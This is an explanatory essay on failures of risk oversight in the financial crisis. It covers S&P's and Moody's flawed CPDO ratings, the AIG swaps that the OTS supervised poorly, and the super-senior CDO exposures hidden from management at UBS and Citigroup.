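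A bank that knows the threshold for a rating can also adjust the product to meet it. Cont and Jessen tried a version of the CPDO that changed its leverage only twice a year, which kept leverage high for longer after gains. The probability of default fell from 1.75 to 0.28 percent, enough to lift the rating from A+ to AAA, but the average loss in a default rose from 3.5 to 15.6 percent of the investment. S&P's test measured only the probability of default, not the size of the loss. They conclude that any product rated this way can reach AAA by "pushing the risk far enough into the tails".

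### Two more ratings

The Australian notes came later in 2006, after spreads had fallen. With lower starting spreads, a CPDO earned less and would lose money if spreads rose back to their average. ABN Amro knew that even at 35 basis points the AAA rating would be "borderline". When S&P rated the first Australian series, Rembrandt 2006-2, on 5 September, the average spread was 31.85 basis points, but S&P relied on simulations from a month earlier that used 36. At the correct spread the notes would have failed to qualify for AAA, even with all the other favourable assumptions. The bank didn't mention this.

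By October S&P's analysts had found both problems themselves. They knew that the standard product could not earn a AAA rating at 32 basis points, and that the volatility assumption had to rise to 25 percent. On 31 October S&P still gave a AAA rating to the next series, Rembrandt 2006-3, without running any simulations, reasoning that it was a copy of the previous one. The spread that day was 29.4 basis points. Correcting either the spread or the volatility would have been enough to deny the rating.

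In internal S&P emails from this period, a senior analyst who had worked on the rating called it "analytical bs at its worst" and said it had nothing to do with the model. A colleague in New York thought that ABN Amro had "simply bulldozed it through" while S&P's own model was unfinished, and suggested keeping the old assumptions for existing deals and changing them for new ones. S&P treated the third series as an existing deal. When another angry exchange came out in court, S&P said it showed conflicting views within a serious process and proved that the agency had not rubber-stamped the bank's opinion. That is a fair point about the analysts, but it does not justify a rating for which S&P ran no model.

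The kind of failure changed within a few months. For the first rating, ABN Amro gave S&P false information, and S&P did not look at data it could easily have checked. By the third rating, S&P's staff had reached the right judgment, but the firm did not act on it.

### The losses and the defences

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which took deposits from councils and advised them, bought A$45 million of the third series and sold about A$16 million of it to 13 councils that later sued. Spreads began a sustained rise in mid-2007. S&P kept the notes at AAA until February 2008, when their net value was below 40 percent of the original investment. The notes cashed out in October, and the councils got back less than 10 percent of their money. The financial crisis set off the losses, but Jagot treated collapse under a sustained rise in spreads as an inherent risk of the product.

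S&P argued that the councils had been careless in buying something they did not understand. According to CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency*, Jagot answered that S&P knew the councils were unsophisticated, that issuers paid for ratings because investors relied on them, and that it would have been "extraordinary" if the councils had not done so. S&P also pointed to its disclaimers. Jagot found them not prominent enough and, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2013) reports, held that enforcing them would make the rating "meaningless". ABN Amro argued that it had hired an independent agency to rate the notes, but this defence failed because the bank knew the rating was misleading.

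On appeal, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but denied owing investors any duty of care. Its main arguments, as described in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014), were that it could not know who might rely on a published rating, so its liability would have no limit, and that the judgment would turn predictions into guarantees. The appeal judges replied that the duty covered only buyers of these notes, who could number at most 80, and required only reasonable care in forming the opinion. An honest and careful forecast that turned out wrong would not breach it. The court divided the councils' losses equally between S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS.

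Clarke and Edwards object that the ruling may encourage people to rely on ratings even more, and that investors who cannot assess a product should pay an adviser who can or put their money elsewhere. Putting the money elsewhere is sound advice, but paying an adviser would not have helped, because LGFS was the councils' trusted adviser and did not understand the notes either. It even bought some for another client whose investment policy, which LGFS itself had written, prohibited derivatives.

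### Moody's coding error

The SEC (2010) found that the bug in Moody's CPDO model raised its results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for just under $1 billion of notes from eleven issuers. The bug was discovered in January 2007, when an analyst in New York was asked to find out why an American investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's.

Moody's corrected the code in February but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee had written that he or she would rather accept lenient assumptions than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrading, partly to protect the firm's reputation and partly to avoid vindicating a competitor that had criticised the ratings. Moody's began downgrading the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions and not mentioning the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error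 in May. Moody's later dismissed three managers, but the SEC brought no fraud case because it was unsure whether American law applied to decisions the committee had made in France and Britain.

### Arithmetic and expertise

Most of these mistakes could have been caught without deep knowledge of credit models. S&P needed to calculate the indices' volatility, look up the spread on the day of the rating and rerun the simulation for the third series. Moody's needed to compare its model with someone else's. S&P had no such comparison, because its model for the CPDO, an ABN Amro product, was adapted from one the bank had built for an earlier product. S&P also used the bank's figure for the most important input.

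Even with correct inputs, the model would have been unsound. Gordy and Willemann tested a later version, with volatility set at 25 percent, starting from the March 2007 spread of 31.6 basis points. Under that version, the chance of spreads passing 70 within six months was well under one in 100,000, yet they reached 73 in July. The model never produced a spread above 102 in ten million simulated years, but the actual spread was 144 by the following February and had reached similar levels in the downturn of 2002.

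S&P's original 35 percent would have matched the average size of the daily moves before the crisis, but not how often extreme moves occurred, because the equation's shocks follow a bell curve. Fixing that requires a different kind of model, in which volatility changes over time, and choosing one takes expertise. Moody's more elaborate model failed similar tests, and still failed them after Gordy and Willemann reversed the changes that Moody's was suspected of making to offset its bug. They suggest that reliable ratings for such products may be impossible.

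Outsiders could see reasons for doubt without solving this problem. Becker's *Australian CPDO judgment reveals S&P and ABN Amro's errors* describes a European bank's head of securitisation who heard about the product at a Moody's conference in late 2006. It made no sense to him that notes based on indices containing BBB-rated companies could be AAA and still pay two percentage points above the interbank rate. Such doubts were not enough to work out the correct rating, and specialists disagreed about it too. The rating agency DBRS thought reasonable assumptions could justify AAA and BBB equally well. Fitch concluded that the first notes did not deserve even AA, and it rated no CPDOs. One of its objections was that the indices had too short a history to support a ten-year forecast, which anyone could confirm because they had begun trading in 2003 and 2004.

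## AIG Financial Products and the Office of Thrift Supervision

A simple calculation would have exposed the false volatility figure in S&P's CPDO model, and a similar one would have shown the danger at AIG, the insurance group that the Federal Reserve rescued in September 2008. AIG had sold credit default swaps on roughly $80 billion of CDOs and would owe its customers cash if the prices of those CDOs fell. Its model did not calculate how much, and its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), did not ask in time.

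### How a savings-bank agency came to supervise an insurer

The OTS supervised AIG because AIG owned a thrift, or savings bank. AIG applied to open the thrift in 1999, and it began business in May 2000. This made the OTS responsible for a group that operated in 130 countries and had about $1 trillion of assets by 2007. The thrift held only about 0.14 percent of the group's assets, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to review the bailouts.

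Congress had written the law on thrift owners to stop a parent company from draining or endangering its savings bank. The OTS could examine the whole group, but it had to defer to state and foreign supervisors on the insurance companies. AIG Financial Products, the subsidiary that sold the swaps, was not an insurance company, so no state supervised it. The 2000 law on derivatives had also exempted the swaps from most regulation. That left the OTS as the only American agency with any authority over the unit.

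The OTS then sought a larger role. A European Union directive required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a home supervisor that oversaw the whole group to a standard equivalent to Europe's own. The OTS set up a unit for such groups in 2004 and lobbied to be recognised as AIG's supervisor. According to *September 2008* (2011), the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the AIG rescue, the agency promised "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries". France's banking supervisor accepted its case in January 2007. Financial Products did much of its business in London, and the decision exempted it from British and other European oversight except where its trades affected a French bank it owned. European supervisors therefore deferred to the OTS, which later said it had gained no new powers.

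Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, argued that AIG chose a lenient supervisor by acquiring a thrift, and the Commission also says that AIG selected a weak one. AIG may well have preferred the OTS, but it cannot have opened the thrift to protect these swaps, because Financial Products sold its first swap on a CDO of this kind in 2004, after the thrift opened.

### Default risk and collateral risk

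Financial Products was a small part of AIG. Its former chief executive, Joseph Cassano, said it had just over 400 employees at its peak (Cassano, 2010), and it contributed 7 percent of the group's net income in 2006. Its main advantage was AIG's guarantee, which let it trade on the parent's AAA rating.

At its peak in 2007 the unit had sold credit protection on $527 billion of debt. The largest part, $379 billion, helped European banks reduce the capital they had to hold and caused AIG little trouble before the rescue. Over 90 percent of the unit's valuation losses in 2007 and 2008 came from roughly $80 billion of protection on "multi-sector" CDOs, which held mortgage securities and other asset-backed debt. The Congressional Oversight Panel traces the losses to 125 of about 44,000 contracts.

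These swaps covered super-senior tranches, so AIG would pay for defaults only if losses wiped out even the AAA tranche. Financial Products modelled long recessions, with downgrades, defaults and partial recoveries, and found that the chance of a loss was remote even in the worst cases. In August 2007 Cassano told investors that it was hard to imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions". He stood by this three years later. Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG's Cassano, Goldman's Lewis* (2010) reports that he told the Commission he "did not expect actual, economic losses on the portfolio".

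But many of the contracts also allowed collateral calls, whose size depended on the CDO's market value, the CDO's rating and AIG's own rating. Suppose a simplified contract covers $1 billion and requires AIG to post collateral for any fall in the CDO's price beyond 8 percent while AIG is rated AA, and beyond 4 percent once it is rated A. If the price falls by 20 percent, AIG must post $120 million. If a rating agency then downgrades AIG to A, the total rises to $160 million, even if the CDO's price stays the same. Posting the cash weakens AIG, which makes another downgrade more likely.

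If the CDO eventually paid in full, AIG would get its collateral back, so a seller with unlimited cash could ignore the price and consider only defaults, which were all the model covered. But AIG's cash was limited, and it had posted about $7 billion of collateral on these swaps by the end of March 2008, $13 billion by the end of June and $32 billion by the end of September, or 44 percent of the amount insured. In the second week of September, the parent company had about $9 billion of cash left. The first actual default on these swaps came in the last quarter of 2008, after the rescue, and cost $15 million.

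That small figure doesn't prove that Cassano was right about defaults. A CDO can be heading for large losses well before it misses a payment, and in August 2008 analysts at Goldman Sachs expected AIG to lose billions of dollars on the swaps even in the long run. Goldman was demanding collateral from AIG, so it had an interest in low valuations, but others also doubted the CDOs. The model left out the collateral risk, and its low estimate of default risk was based on weaker evidence than AIG supposed.

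Financial Products noticed that mortgage lending standards were slipping and decided in December 2005 to stop selling swaps on subprime CDOs, but it still sold some that it had already committed to. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) puts the total from September 2005 to July 2006 at 37 deals, including one on a CDO whose assets were 93 percent subprime. The unit also kept its existing swaps and hedged them only slightly. Some CDO managers could replace old securities with new ones, so the portfolio kept gaining exposure to the weaker loans of 2006 and 2007 after AIG had decided to avoid them.

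### AIG's own risk officers

AIG's risk officers were better placed than any supervisor to discover the collateral terms. Robert Lewis became the group's first chief risk officer in 2004, and *Testimony of Robert E. Lewis* (2010) describes how he set up a department to manage risk across the whole company. Cassano maintained that AIG had reviewed every swap. Yet Lewis and several other senior executives told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they learned of the collateral terms only when the first demands arrived in July 2007. They had apparently reviewed the chance of default without asking what else the contracts required AIG to pay.

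After the demands arrived, Financial Products kept some of AIG's staff away from the valuations. Joseph St. Denis handled accounting policy at the unit. Cassano had earlier praised him, and he had been told that his position was critical to the unit's relationship with its parent. By St. Denis's account, Cassano told him in September 2007 that he had deliberately excluded him from valuing the super-senior swaps because he feared St. Denis would "pollute the process". St. Denis resigned.

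Lewis's risk department also had trouble getting access to the unit's models and assumptions. AIG's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, identified this as a deficiency, along with a material weakness in how the unit valued its swaps. AIG disclosed the material weakness in February 2008 under pressure from the auditor. Before July 2007, AIG's risk officers could have asked for the contracts and read them. By that autumn, the unit they were supposed to check was deciding how much they could see, and AIG's senior management allowed it.

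### The supervision, 2004 to 2008

The OTS's acting director, Scott Polakoff, described the agency's work in detail at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2009, recorded in *American International Group* (2009). The table combines his account with later testimony and the findings of the two inquiries.

| Date | What the OTS did | What was happening at AIG |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Began targeted reviews of several businesses, including Financial Products | Financial Products built up its CDO swaps |
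| March 2006 | Reported weaknesses at Financial Products to AIG's board, including in stress testing and in measuring credit risk | The unit had decided to stop selling subprime swaps but kept those it had |
| Early 2007 | Reviewed Financial Products and recommended that it revisit its model's assumptions | The subprime market was deteriorating |
| July 2007 | Made a limited review of the swaps, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a fuller review | Goldman Sachs made its first collateral call a week later, for almost $2 billion |
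| October 2007 | Told the board to improve risk reporting and take a larger part in overseeing risk | AIG was about to report a $352 million charge on the swaps |
| March 2008 | Downgraded AIG's examination rating | AIG had disclosed $11 billion of valuation losses and the material weakness |
| August 2008 | Told the New York Fed that it was comfortable with AIG's liquidity, and accepted AIG's plan to repair its controls | AIG had posted over $13 billion of collateral |
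| September 2008 | Began an in-depth review of the swaps | AIG asked the Federal Reserve for help ten days later |
| October 2008 | Finished the review | The government had controlled AIG for weeks |

Some of the OTS's criticisms were sound. In a letter of 10 March 2008, quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008), it warned that AIG's oversight of Financial Products "lacks critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity". This accurately described the trouble Lewis's department was having. But most of the criticisms concerned procedures, such as documentation, lines of authority and reporting to the board. An examiner can find such faults without knowing whether a particular position could bankrupt the firm, and AIG could correct them without getting rid of any swaps.

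The March 2006 criticism of stress testing came closest to the real problem. A useful test would have assumed a large fall in CDO prices and calculated the resulting collateral calls, but there is no sign that the OTS required one. Joseph Gonzales, its examiner in charge of AIG, told the Commission that the agency did not know about the swaps at first, even though AIG's annual reports described them and gave their total amount.

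The two reviews of 2007 are hard to reconcile. Polakoff emphasised that the OTS had told AIG to reconsider its assumptions, while the Commission emphasised that in July the OTS had thought the risk too small to measure. Perhaps the agency raised the question, then accepted the company's answer because the model showed only a remote chance of loss until June 2007. According to the blog emptywheel (2009), which draws on an article by the journalist Matt Taibbi, the OTS official C.K. Lee believed the swaps were "fairly benign products" because AIG had told the agency so.

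The agency blamed a shortage of time and staff for postponing the fuller review. The shortage was real, since the Government Accountability Office had found that the OTS had only one insurance specialist. But it is a weaker excuse for the delay after February 2008, by which time AIG had reported billions of dollars of losses on these swaps and admitted it couldn't value them properly. Brad Waring, who had run the OTS's supervision of conglomerates, called the delay "in hindsight, a bad choice".

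### Too little authority or too little understanding

Michael Finn, the OTS's regional director for the north-east, gave the fullest defence of the agency in his *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010) to the Congressional Oversight Panel. He argued that Congress had given the OTS power over thrift owners to protect thrifts, and that nobody had asked it to protect the financial system. He said that Financial Products had no dealings with AIG's thrift, that credit default swaps were unregulated, and that European recognition added nothing to the agency's legal powers. He also pointed to the warnings the OTS had given AIG's board and management from 2006 onwards.

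The OTS succeeded at the narrow task that Finn describes. In September 2008 it restricted the thrift's dealings with the rest of AIG, and the thrift remained well capitalised. American law limited what the OTS could order a parent company to do. It could restrict an activity if it had reasonable cause to believe that the activity seriously threatened the thrift, and in 2005 it would have struggled to show that the swaps posed such a threat.

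The Commission rejected the defence. It found that Finn had ignored responsibilities the OTS "had actively sought" in Europe, and that the agency had undermined its claim that it lacked authority by examining Financial Products. OTS examiners complained that Cassano cooperated little, and Gonzales overheard an employee say that Cassano thought they were exceeding their remit, but they examined the unit anyway. A witness at a House hearing, quoted by the Congressional Oversight Panel, granted that the swaps were unregulated but said they "absolutely, positively fell within a company that OTS regulated".

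Polakoff's testimony also weakens Finn's case. He told the Senate Banking Committee that the OTS should have directed AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005 and to try to dispose of some of them, so he presumably thought the agency had the means to do this. He attributed the failure to a lack of understanding, because the agency had concentrated on the creditworthiness of the CDOs and overlooked the cash that AIG might need. Even in 2009 he put the swaps AIG held when it stopped selling them variously at $50 billion, $65 billion and $80 billion. He may have been counting different things, but he didn't say so.

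John Reich, the agency's director until early 2009, told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue—no idea" how much AIG might owe on its swaps. He also said that he did not understand what the European role required of his agency, and was never sure what authority it had over Financial Products. He compared the OTS supervising AIG to "a gnat on an elephant", and said the agency had thought it could grow into the job.

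Reich's account supports the Commission's finding that the OTS lacked the capability to supervise AIG. It calls for some caution, because his agency had barely examined the swaps, which gave him a reason to say the task was impossible. AIG had published its losses on the swaps in February 2008, so Reich could have learned the rough size of the problem from the company's accounts. Until mid-2007 the OTS mostly did not look at the swaps. It probably would have struggled to judge them, but it put off a serious attempt until AIG was about to fail.

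A better supervisor might not have prevented the losses either. The Panel thought it unlikely that any supervisor could have stopped a build-up of risk that AIG's own managers failed to understand. Polakoff noted that the rating agencies and the auditor had also accepted the model's assumptions, so an OTS examiner who sought a second opinion in 2005 might have been told that the assumptions were acceptable.

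### The New York Fed's analysts

The evidence about 2008 is better because a second group of officials examined AIG that summer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not supervise AIG, but in August it set up a team to study the funding of AIG and GE Capital, another very large finance company, as it considered which institutions might need emergency loans. OTS officials met the team and said they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's liquidity and confident that it could raise more money if it had to.

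Days later Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that AIG was under "increasing capital and liquidity pressure" and seemed to need substantial long-term funds. He pointed to the collateral AIG had already posted on the swaps and the further collateral calls a downgrade would cause. He also listed AIG's investment losses, its large debts falling due, its commitments to buy CDOs and its limited emergency credit. By early September his colleague Danielle Vicente was calling the company's liquidity position "precarious".

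Both analysts compared the cash AIG might have to pay with the cash it could raise, which required no new model of mortgage defaults. Some of their information even came from the OTS, whose field examiner briefed New York Fed staff on AIG's condition in August. The OTS had supervised AIG for eight years and had kept staff at the company's headquarters for at least two, yet outsiders identified the main danger within weeks. By then, the gap in understanding on this point was small enough for competent analysts to close quickly.

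They had information that an examiner in 2005 would not have had. The losses and collateral payments were public, Bear Stearns had shown how fast a firm could run out of money, and the rating agencies were openly threatening to downgrade AIG. The OTS had some reason for confidence, since AIG had raised $20 billion from investors in May. The New York Fed's staff didn't foresee the collapse either. Vicente doubted that AIG needed a Federal Reserve lending facility to survive. On 14 September, two days before the rescue, another staff member dismissed AIG's threat to sell assets as an attempt to "scare policymakers" into lending.

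In 2005, it would have been much easier to ask what would happen if CDO prices collapsed than to predict that they would. A 30 percent fall on $80 billion of CDOs would have reduced their value by $24 billion, and an examiner could then have used the contracts to work out how much of that AIG would have to post as collateral. AIG had lost its AAA rating in March 2005, so an examiner also had an obvious reason to check the effect of a further downgrade. Many people would have called a 30 percent fall absurd for something supposedly safer than AAA, but the calculation would at least have shown the OTS that AIG's survival depended on their being right.

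### Securities lending and the state supervisors

AIG had a second large exposure to mortgages, and supervisors had clear authority over this one. Its American life insurers held bonds to back their policies and earned extra income by lending some of those bonds to banks and brokers. The borrowers gave cash as collateral and could demand it back at short notice. Insurers normally keep such cash in safe investments they can sell quickly, but from late 2005 AIG put much of it into mortgage securities. When the collateral pool peaked at $76 billion in 2007, these securities made up 60 percent of it.

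An AIG memorandum dated 20 December 2005 covered how to invest this cash. That same month, Financial Products decided to stop selling subprime swaps. One part of the group was buying mortgage securities while another concluded that mortgage lending was getting worse. AIG's central risk department was supposed to catch such contradictions, but it failed to stop this one.

New York's insurance supervisors noticed the mortgage securities in mid-2006 but did not object, because they were rated AAA and easy to sell at the time. According to a New York official's account in a Commission memorandum by Noonan (2010), the leading states began examining the programme in early 2007, and AIG had not fully disclosed how it worked. In mid-2007, Texas, the lead state for AIG's life insurers, identified the concentration in mortgages. The states then required monthly reports, and AIG agreed to shrink the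 programme and guarantee part of its losses.

They understood the problem sooner than the OTS understood the swaps, and acted on it. But they let AIG move slowly so that the insurers wouldn't have to sell mortgage securities at a loss. The pool was still $58 billion in September 2008, when borrowers who had heard about the trouble at Financial Products rushed to get their money back. They demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

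Dinallo told the Senate Banking Committee that securities lending had little to do with AIG's failure. He said the life insurers had lost about $17 billion on some $400 billion of assets and would have remained solvent without federal help. His department checked 25 other companies' lending programmes and found none with the same trouble, which he took as evidence that Financial Products had caused the run. Senator Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, put the loss at $21 billion and regarded the programme as one of two origins of the collapse.

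Dinallo is probably right that the swaps started the run. But his argument shows only that the insurers might have survived if their parent had been healthy, and AIG needed cash for both businesses at once. The Congressional Oversight Panel observes that one version of the states' defence counted on money from the parent that Financial Products also needed. New York later said the insurers could have managed without that money, but even if they could, the programme made a private rescue harder to arrange in September. Dinallo also conceded that monitoring before 2007 had been worse than it should have been.

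The OTS was the only American agency responsible for considering both exposures together. At a meeting of AIG's supervisors in November 2007, the Texas supervisors told the OTS about the mortgage securities, including $1 billion of losses to date, and afterwards they discussed the matter privately with its staff. The OTS did not follow up with the Texas supervisors.

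## The boards and senior managers of UBS and Citigroup

When AIG stopped selling protection on subprime CDOs, the banks that built them lost their best-known taker of super-senior risk. Several kept building CDOs and held the risk themselves. Gary Gorton, the Yale professor who had designed AIG's model, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this "just seemed kind of odd". Unlike the OTS, the directors and senior managers of these banks employed the traders and could demand any report they wanted. Yet those at UBS, the largest Swiss bank, and Citigroup, one of the largest American ones, say they learned the size of the positions only in August and September 2007, after the market had turned.

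### How $50 billion disappeared from UBS's risk reports

UBS lost more in the crisis than any other European bank. It wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, including $21.7 billion on super-senior tranches, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a review by the bank's home supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission.

UBS held $50 billion of these tranches just before the crisis. It had kept many of them from CDOs it built itself, because they paid too little interest to attract many investors. But UBS also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, according to its April 2008 report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The tranches were attractive because UBS could borrow cheaply with its AA+ credit rating, and until the summer of 2007 it charged all its departments the same rate for that money, whatever they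 did with it. The CDO desk earned only a small margin on each tranche, so it needed many of them.

The desk hedged the largest group of tranches by buying protection against only the first losses, usually 2 to 4 percent of the tranche, and then regarded the tranche as fully hedged. Salmon, a financial journalist, read the description several times and still wasn't sure what it meant. The table shows the effect on a $1 billion tranche with 3 percent protection.

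| Fall in the tranche's value | Loss | Covered by the hedge | Left with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $10 million | nothing |
| 3% | $30 million | $30 million | nothing |
| 10% | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| 40% | $400 million | $30 million | $370 million |

The desk chose the amount of protection by studying past prices, which had barely moved. VaR relied on the same kind of history. Suppose the price of the tranche typically moved by 0.05 percent a day. The bell-curve method described earlier then gives a ten-day VaR of about $3.7 million on $1 billion. The hedge covers the first $30 million of losses, so the VaR of the tranche and hedge together is zero. Fifty such hedged tranches also have a VaR of zero, so a manager who saw only that figure could not tell whether the bank held $1 billion or $50 billion.

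UBS's staff considered such positions "VaR neutral" and left them out of key risk reports. Senior managers saw only the bank's net subprime positions, which left out any tranche the staff counted as hedged, whether its protection was complete or only 2 percent. Most business lines also had no limit on the face value of their holdings. By the end of 2007 the thinly hedged tranches had caused about 63 percent of the super-senior losses, and much of the protection had run out.

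UBS hedged other tranches individually with specialist bond insurers. These insurers had also promised to cover CDOs, so a fall in CDO values would weaken them just when UBS needed them to pay. The bank relied mainly on its internal ratings of the insurers, and those ratings did not reflect this connection.

### Ratings in place of the underlying loans

Risk managers at UBS would have had trouble checking a CDO against its mortgages because the bank's data systems held too little information about the loans, including the years they were made. Staff used the AAA rating instead, and it fed into the VaR model, the stress tests and the reports to management. The Swiss commission describes a chain reaction in which each layer of control accepted the error of the one before. On this point, all of UBS's layers of control relied on a single check by the rating agencies.

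UBS's internal auditors reviewed losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business that UBS closed in May 2007. During the review, they told a group risk committee that a AAA rating on a CDO was not equivalent to the same rating on a company's bonds. The committee asked for a thorough search for similar risks in the investment bank, but the results came after the crisis had begun.

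UBS's research analysts knew that the loans were poor. They gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and from early 2007 they questioned whether models could value subprime securities at all. But they didn't expect the AAA securities to lose value, so they gave no warning about the tranches that did the most damage. UBS still needed to work out what bad loans would do to a CDO built from BBB tranches, but the CDO's AAA rating made that work seem unnecessary.

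### What reached the top of UBS

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission described internal reports to UBS's senior management as "consistently optimistic" until mid-2007. The reports cited the hedges, the AAA ratings and the ease of selling the tranches. The group's executive board relied mainly on stress tests, but staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The approval process gave no better view, because control staff approved the thin hedges one transaction at a time, after UBS already owned the tranche. A review of the whole strategy might have led to a limit on its size, but the bank was still preparing one in mid-2007 and dropped it when the market turned.

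UBS (2010) reported to its shareholders that the investment bank's managers grasped the possible scale of the problem only at the end of July 2007. The managers told the chairman, his two full-time deputies and the rest of the executive board on 6 August. UBS warned the market eight days later.

The leaders of UBS were cautious about risks they recognised, and repeatedly turned down their investment bank's requests for higher risk limits. After heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank strongly preferred to hold securities it could sell rather than loans it could not, which made AAA-rated mortgage securities look prudent. UBS even invested part of its liquidity reserve in AAA asset-backed securities, which it expected it could sell within a month, and wrote off $1.99 billion on them.

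A cap on the size of the balance sheet would have restrained UBS's CDO desk even if nobody understood CDOs. Senior managers had discussed a cap since 2005, but a group risk committee rejected it as late as March 2007. The Swiss commission blames the delay partly on excessive confidence in the bank's existing controls. It also calls the decision a legitimate business judgement, which seems generous given how much depended on those controls.

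The commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken ruinous risks to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The best support for this is that the desk added to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007 and its managers considered asking for higher limits, whereas people who expected a collapse would have been selling.

Pay could still have discouraged them from asking questions. According to the shareholder report quoted in Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS*, bonuses took no formal account of the "quality or sustainability" of earnings. Traders also pressed the risk controllers for quick decisions, and the controllers tended to check as quickly and as little as they could. UBS admitted that its market risk team had failed to "challenge" the CDO desk sufficiently, Lanka Business Online reported.

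The Swiss commission had reasons to be lenient. It had supervised UBS throughout the boom, and it based much of its investigation on the bank's own inquiry. It insisted that nobody could have foreseen the practical consequences of the subprime crisis, but also recorded that some competitors began cutting their exposure in the third quarter of 2006. It found that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, but it took no action against individuals and did not judge the fitness of people who had already left the bank.

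### Citigroup's liquidity puts

Citigroup had about $43 billion of super-senior exposure. It held $16 billion of the tranches directly. The other $27 billion came from liquidity puts and similar promises, according to questions that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) sent to the bank after its hearings.

A liquidity put was Citigroup's promise to buy a CDO's commercial paper if nobody else would. Commercial paper is debt that falls due within months. The CDO sold it to finance its super-senior tranche, and had to sell new paper each time the old paper fell due. While investors kept buying, they financed the tranche and Citigroup provided no money. When they stopped in 2007, Citigroup had to provide the money and took on the tranche's risk just as other investors were refusing it.

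Unlike the hedged tranches at UBS, these positions were visible to Citigroup's risk managers. Murray Barnes, who had worked in the bank's independent risk group, testified that the group set a limit on the face value of the super-senior positions, including those from the liquidity puts (Barnes, 2010). Most business lines at UBS had no such limit. Citigroup's limit seemed reasonable for assets with almost no risk, so it gave little protection once they proved risky.

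Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, and Robert Rubin, who chaired the executive committee of its board, both said they had been unaware of the CDO exposure until September 2007. Bill Thomas, the vice chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found this hard to believe, HousingWire reported from the hearing. Both men had an obvious interest in claiming ignorance. But Prince also said that if someone had told him the bank was putting $40 billion of AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention", according to the transcript quoted by HousingWire. This is more damaging than admitting ignorance, because it implies that an accurate report would have changed nothing.

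His reasoning has some force, because the holding was only 2 percent of the bank's assets and no chief executive can examine every holding of that size on a $2 trillion balance sheet. But whether a loss could threaten the bank depends on its size relative to capital, not assets. If the bank's capital were 5 percent of its assets, the $40 billion holding would equal 40 percent of its capital. Prince also assumed that the paper was "zero risk," when a senior manager should have asked whether so large a position could lose money.

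Rubin instead said in his defence that almost no financial models, including those of Citigroup and the rating agencies, had allowed for such a large fall in house prices. This explains why the models gave low estimates of risk, but it is a weaker excuse for no one at the top asking what would happen if the models were wrong.

On 15 October 2007, Citigroup told investors that its subprime exposure was $13 billion. By their own account, Prince and Rubin had known about the CDO exposure since September, so ignorance cannot explain the low figure. The bank may still have thought that tranches ranked above AAA did not count as subprime. In November, the month Prince resigned, it raised the figure to $55 billion by including the super-senior positions and the puts. Until then, outsiders had seen less than a quarter of the total for about three more weeks.

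The OCC, Citigroup's main federal supervisor, wrote in a letter of 14 February 2008 that the bank's risk management "had insufficient authority" and that its board "had no effective oversight role". The letter, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review (2011), also criticised how the bank valued its CDOs. Eight days later Prince's successor, Vikram Pandit, attested in the annual report that the bank's financial controls were sound. *Citigroup* (2014), a law-review case study, puts the bank's write-downs on all its loans and investments at more than $130 billion by the end of 2009. The government provided $45 billion of new capital to keep the bank from failing.

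### Whether expert directors would have helped

The losses at UBS led investors to complain that its directors did not know enough about finance. FinanceAsia noted that the board included prominent industrialists from BMW and Fiat but, according to the bank's website, only one finance expert, a former head of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. That count presumably left out the full-time chairman and his deputies. The complaint is harder to make about Citigroup. Few directors at any company had better credentials than Rubin, who had been co-chairman of Goldman Sachs and then Treasury secretary.

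Two cases can't settle the matter, but economists have looked for a pattern across many banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared the share of financial experts among each American bank's independent directors with the bank's risk before the crisis and its performance before and during it. If ignorance on boards had been the main problem, banks with a larger share of experts should have taken less risk or at least come through the crisis better.

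The study found instead that banks with more expert directors took more risk before 2007, based on both balance-sheet and market data. These banks performed slightly better in the boom and much worse in the crisis. In an earlier draft, Minton and colleagues reported that expertise was associated with lower share returns during the crisis and a larger fall in the bank's market value relative to its assets, especially at larger banks.

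Minton and colleagues suggest that the experts supported more risk because it looked profitable for shareholders at the time. Shareholders keep the gains if a risky strategy works, while creditors and taxpayers bear part of the loss if it fails badly enough. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders may therefore want the bank to take more risk. Minton and colleagues also tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they proposed, and concluded that this did not explain the results.

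The study can't show what would have happened if UBS's directors had understood super-senior tranches. General financial experience doesn't mean that a director could evaluate a CDO, and a bank may have recruited directors who knew about trading because it already planned to expand its trading. But the study does count against the idea that a bank becomes safer simply by appointing more people with financial backgrounds.

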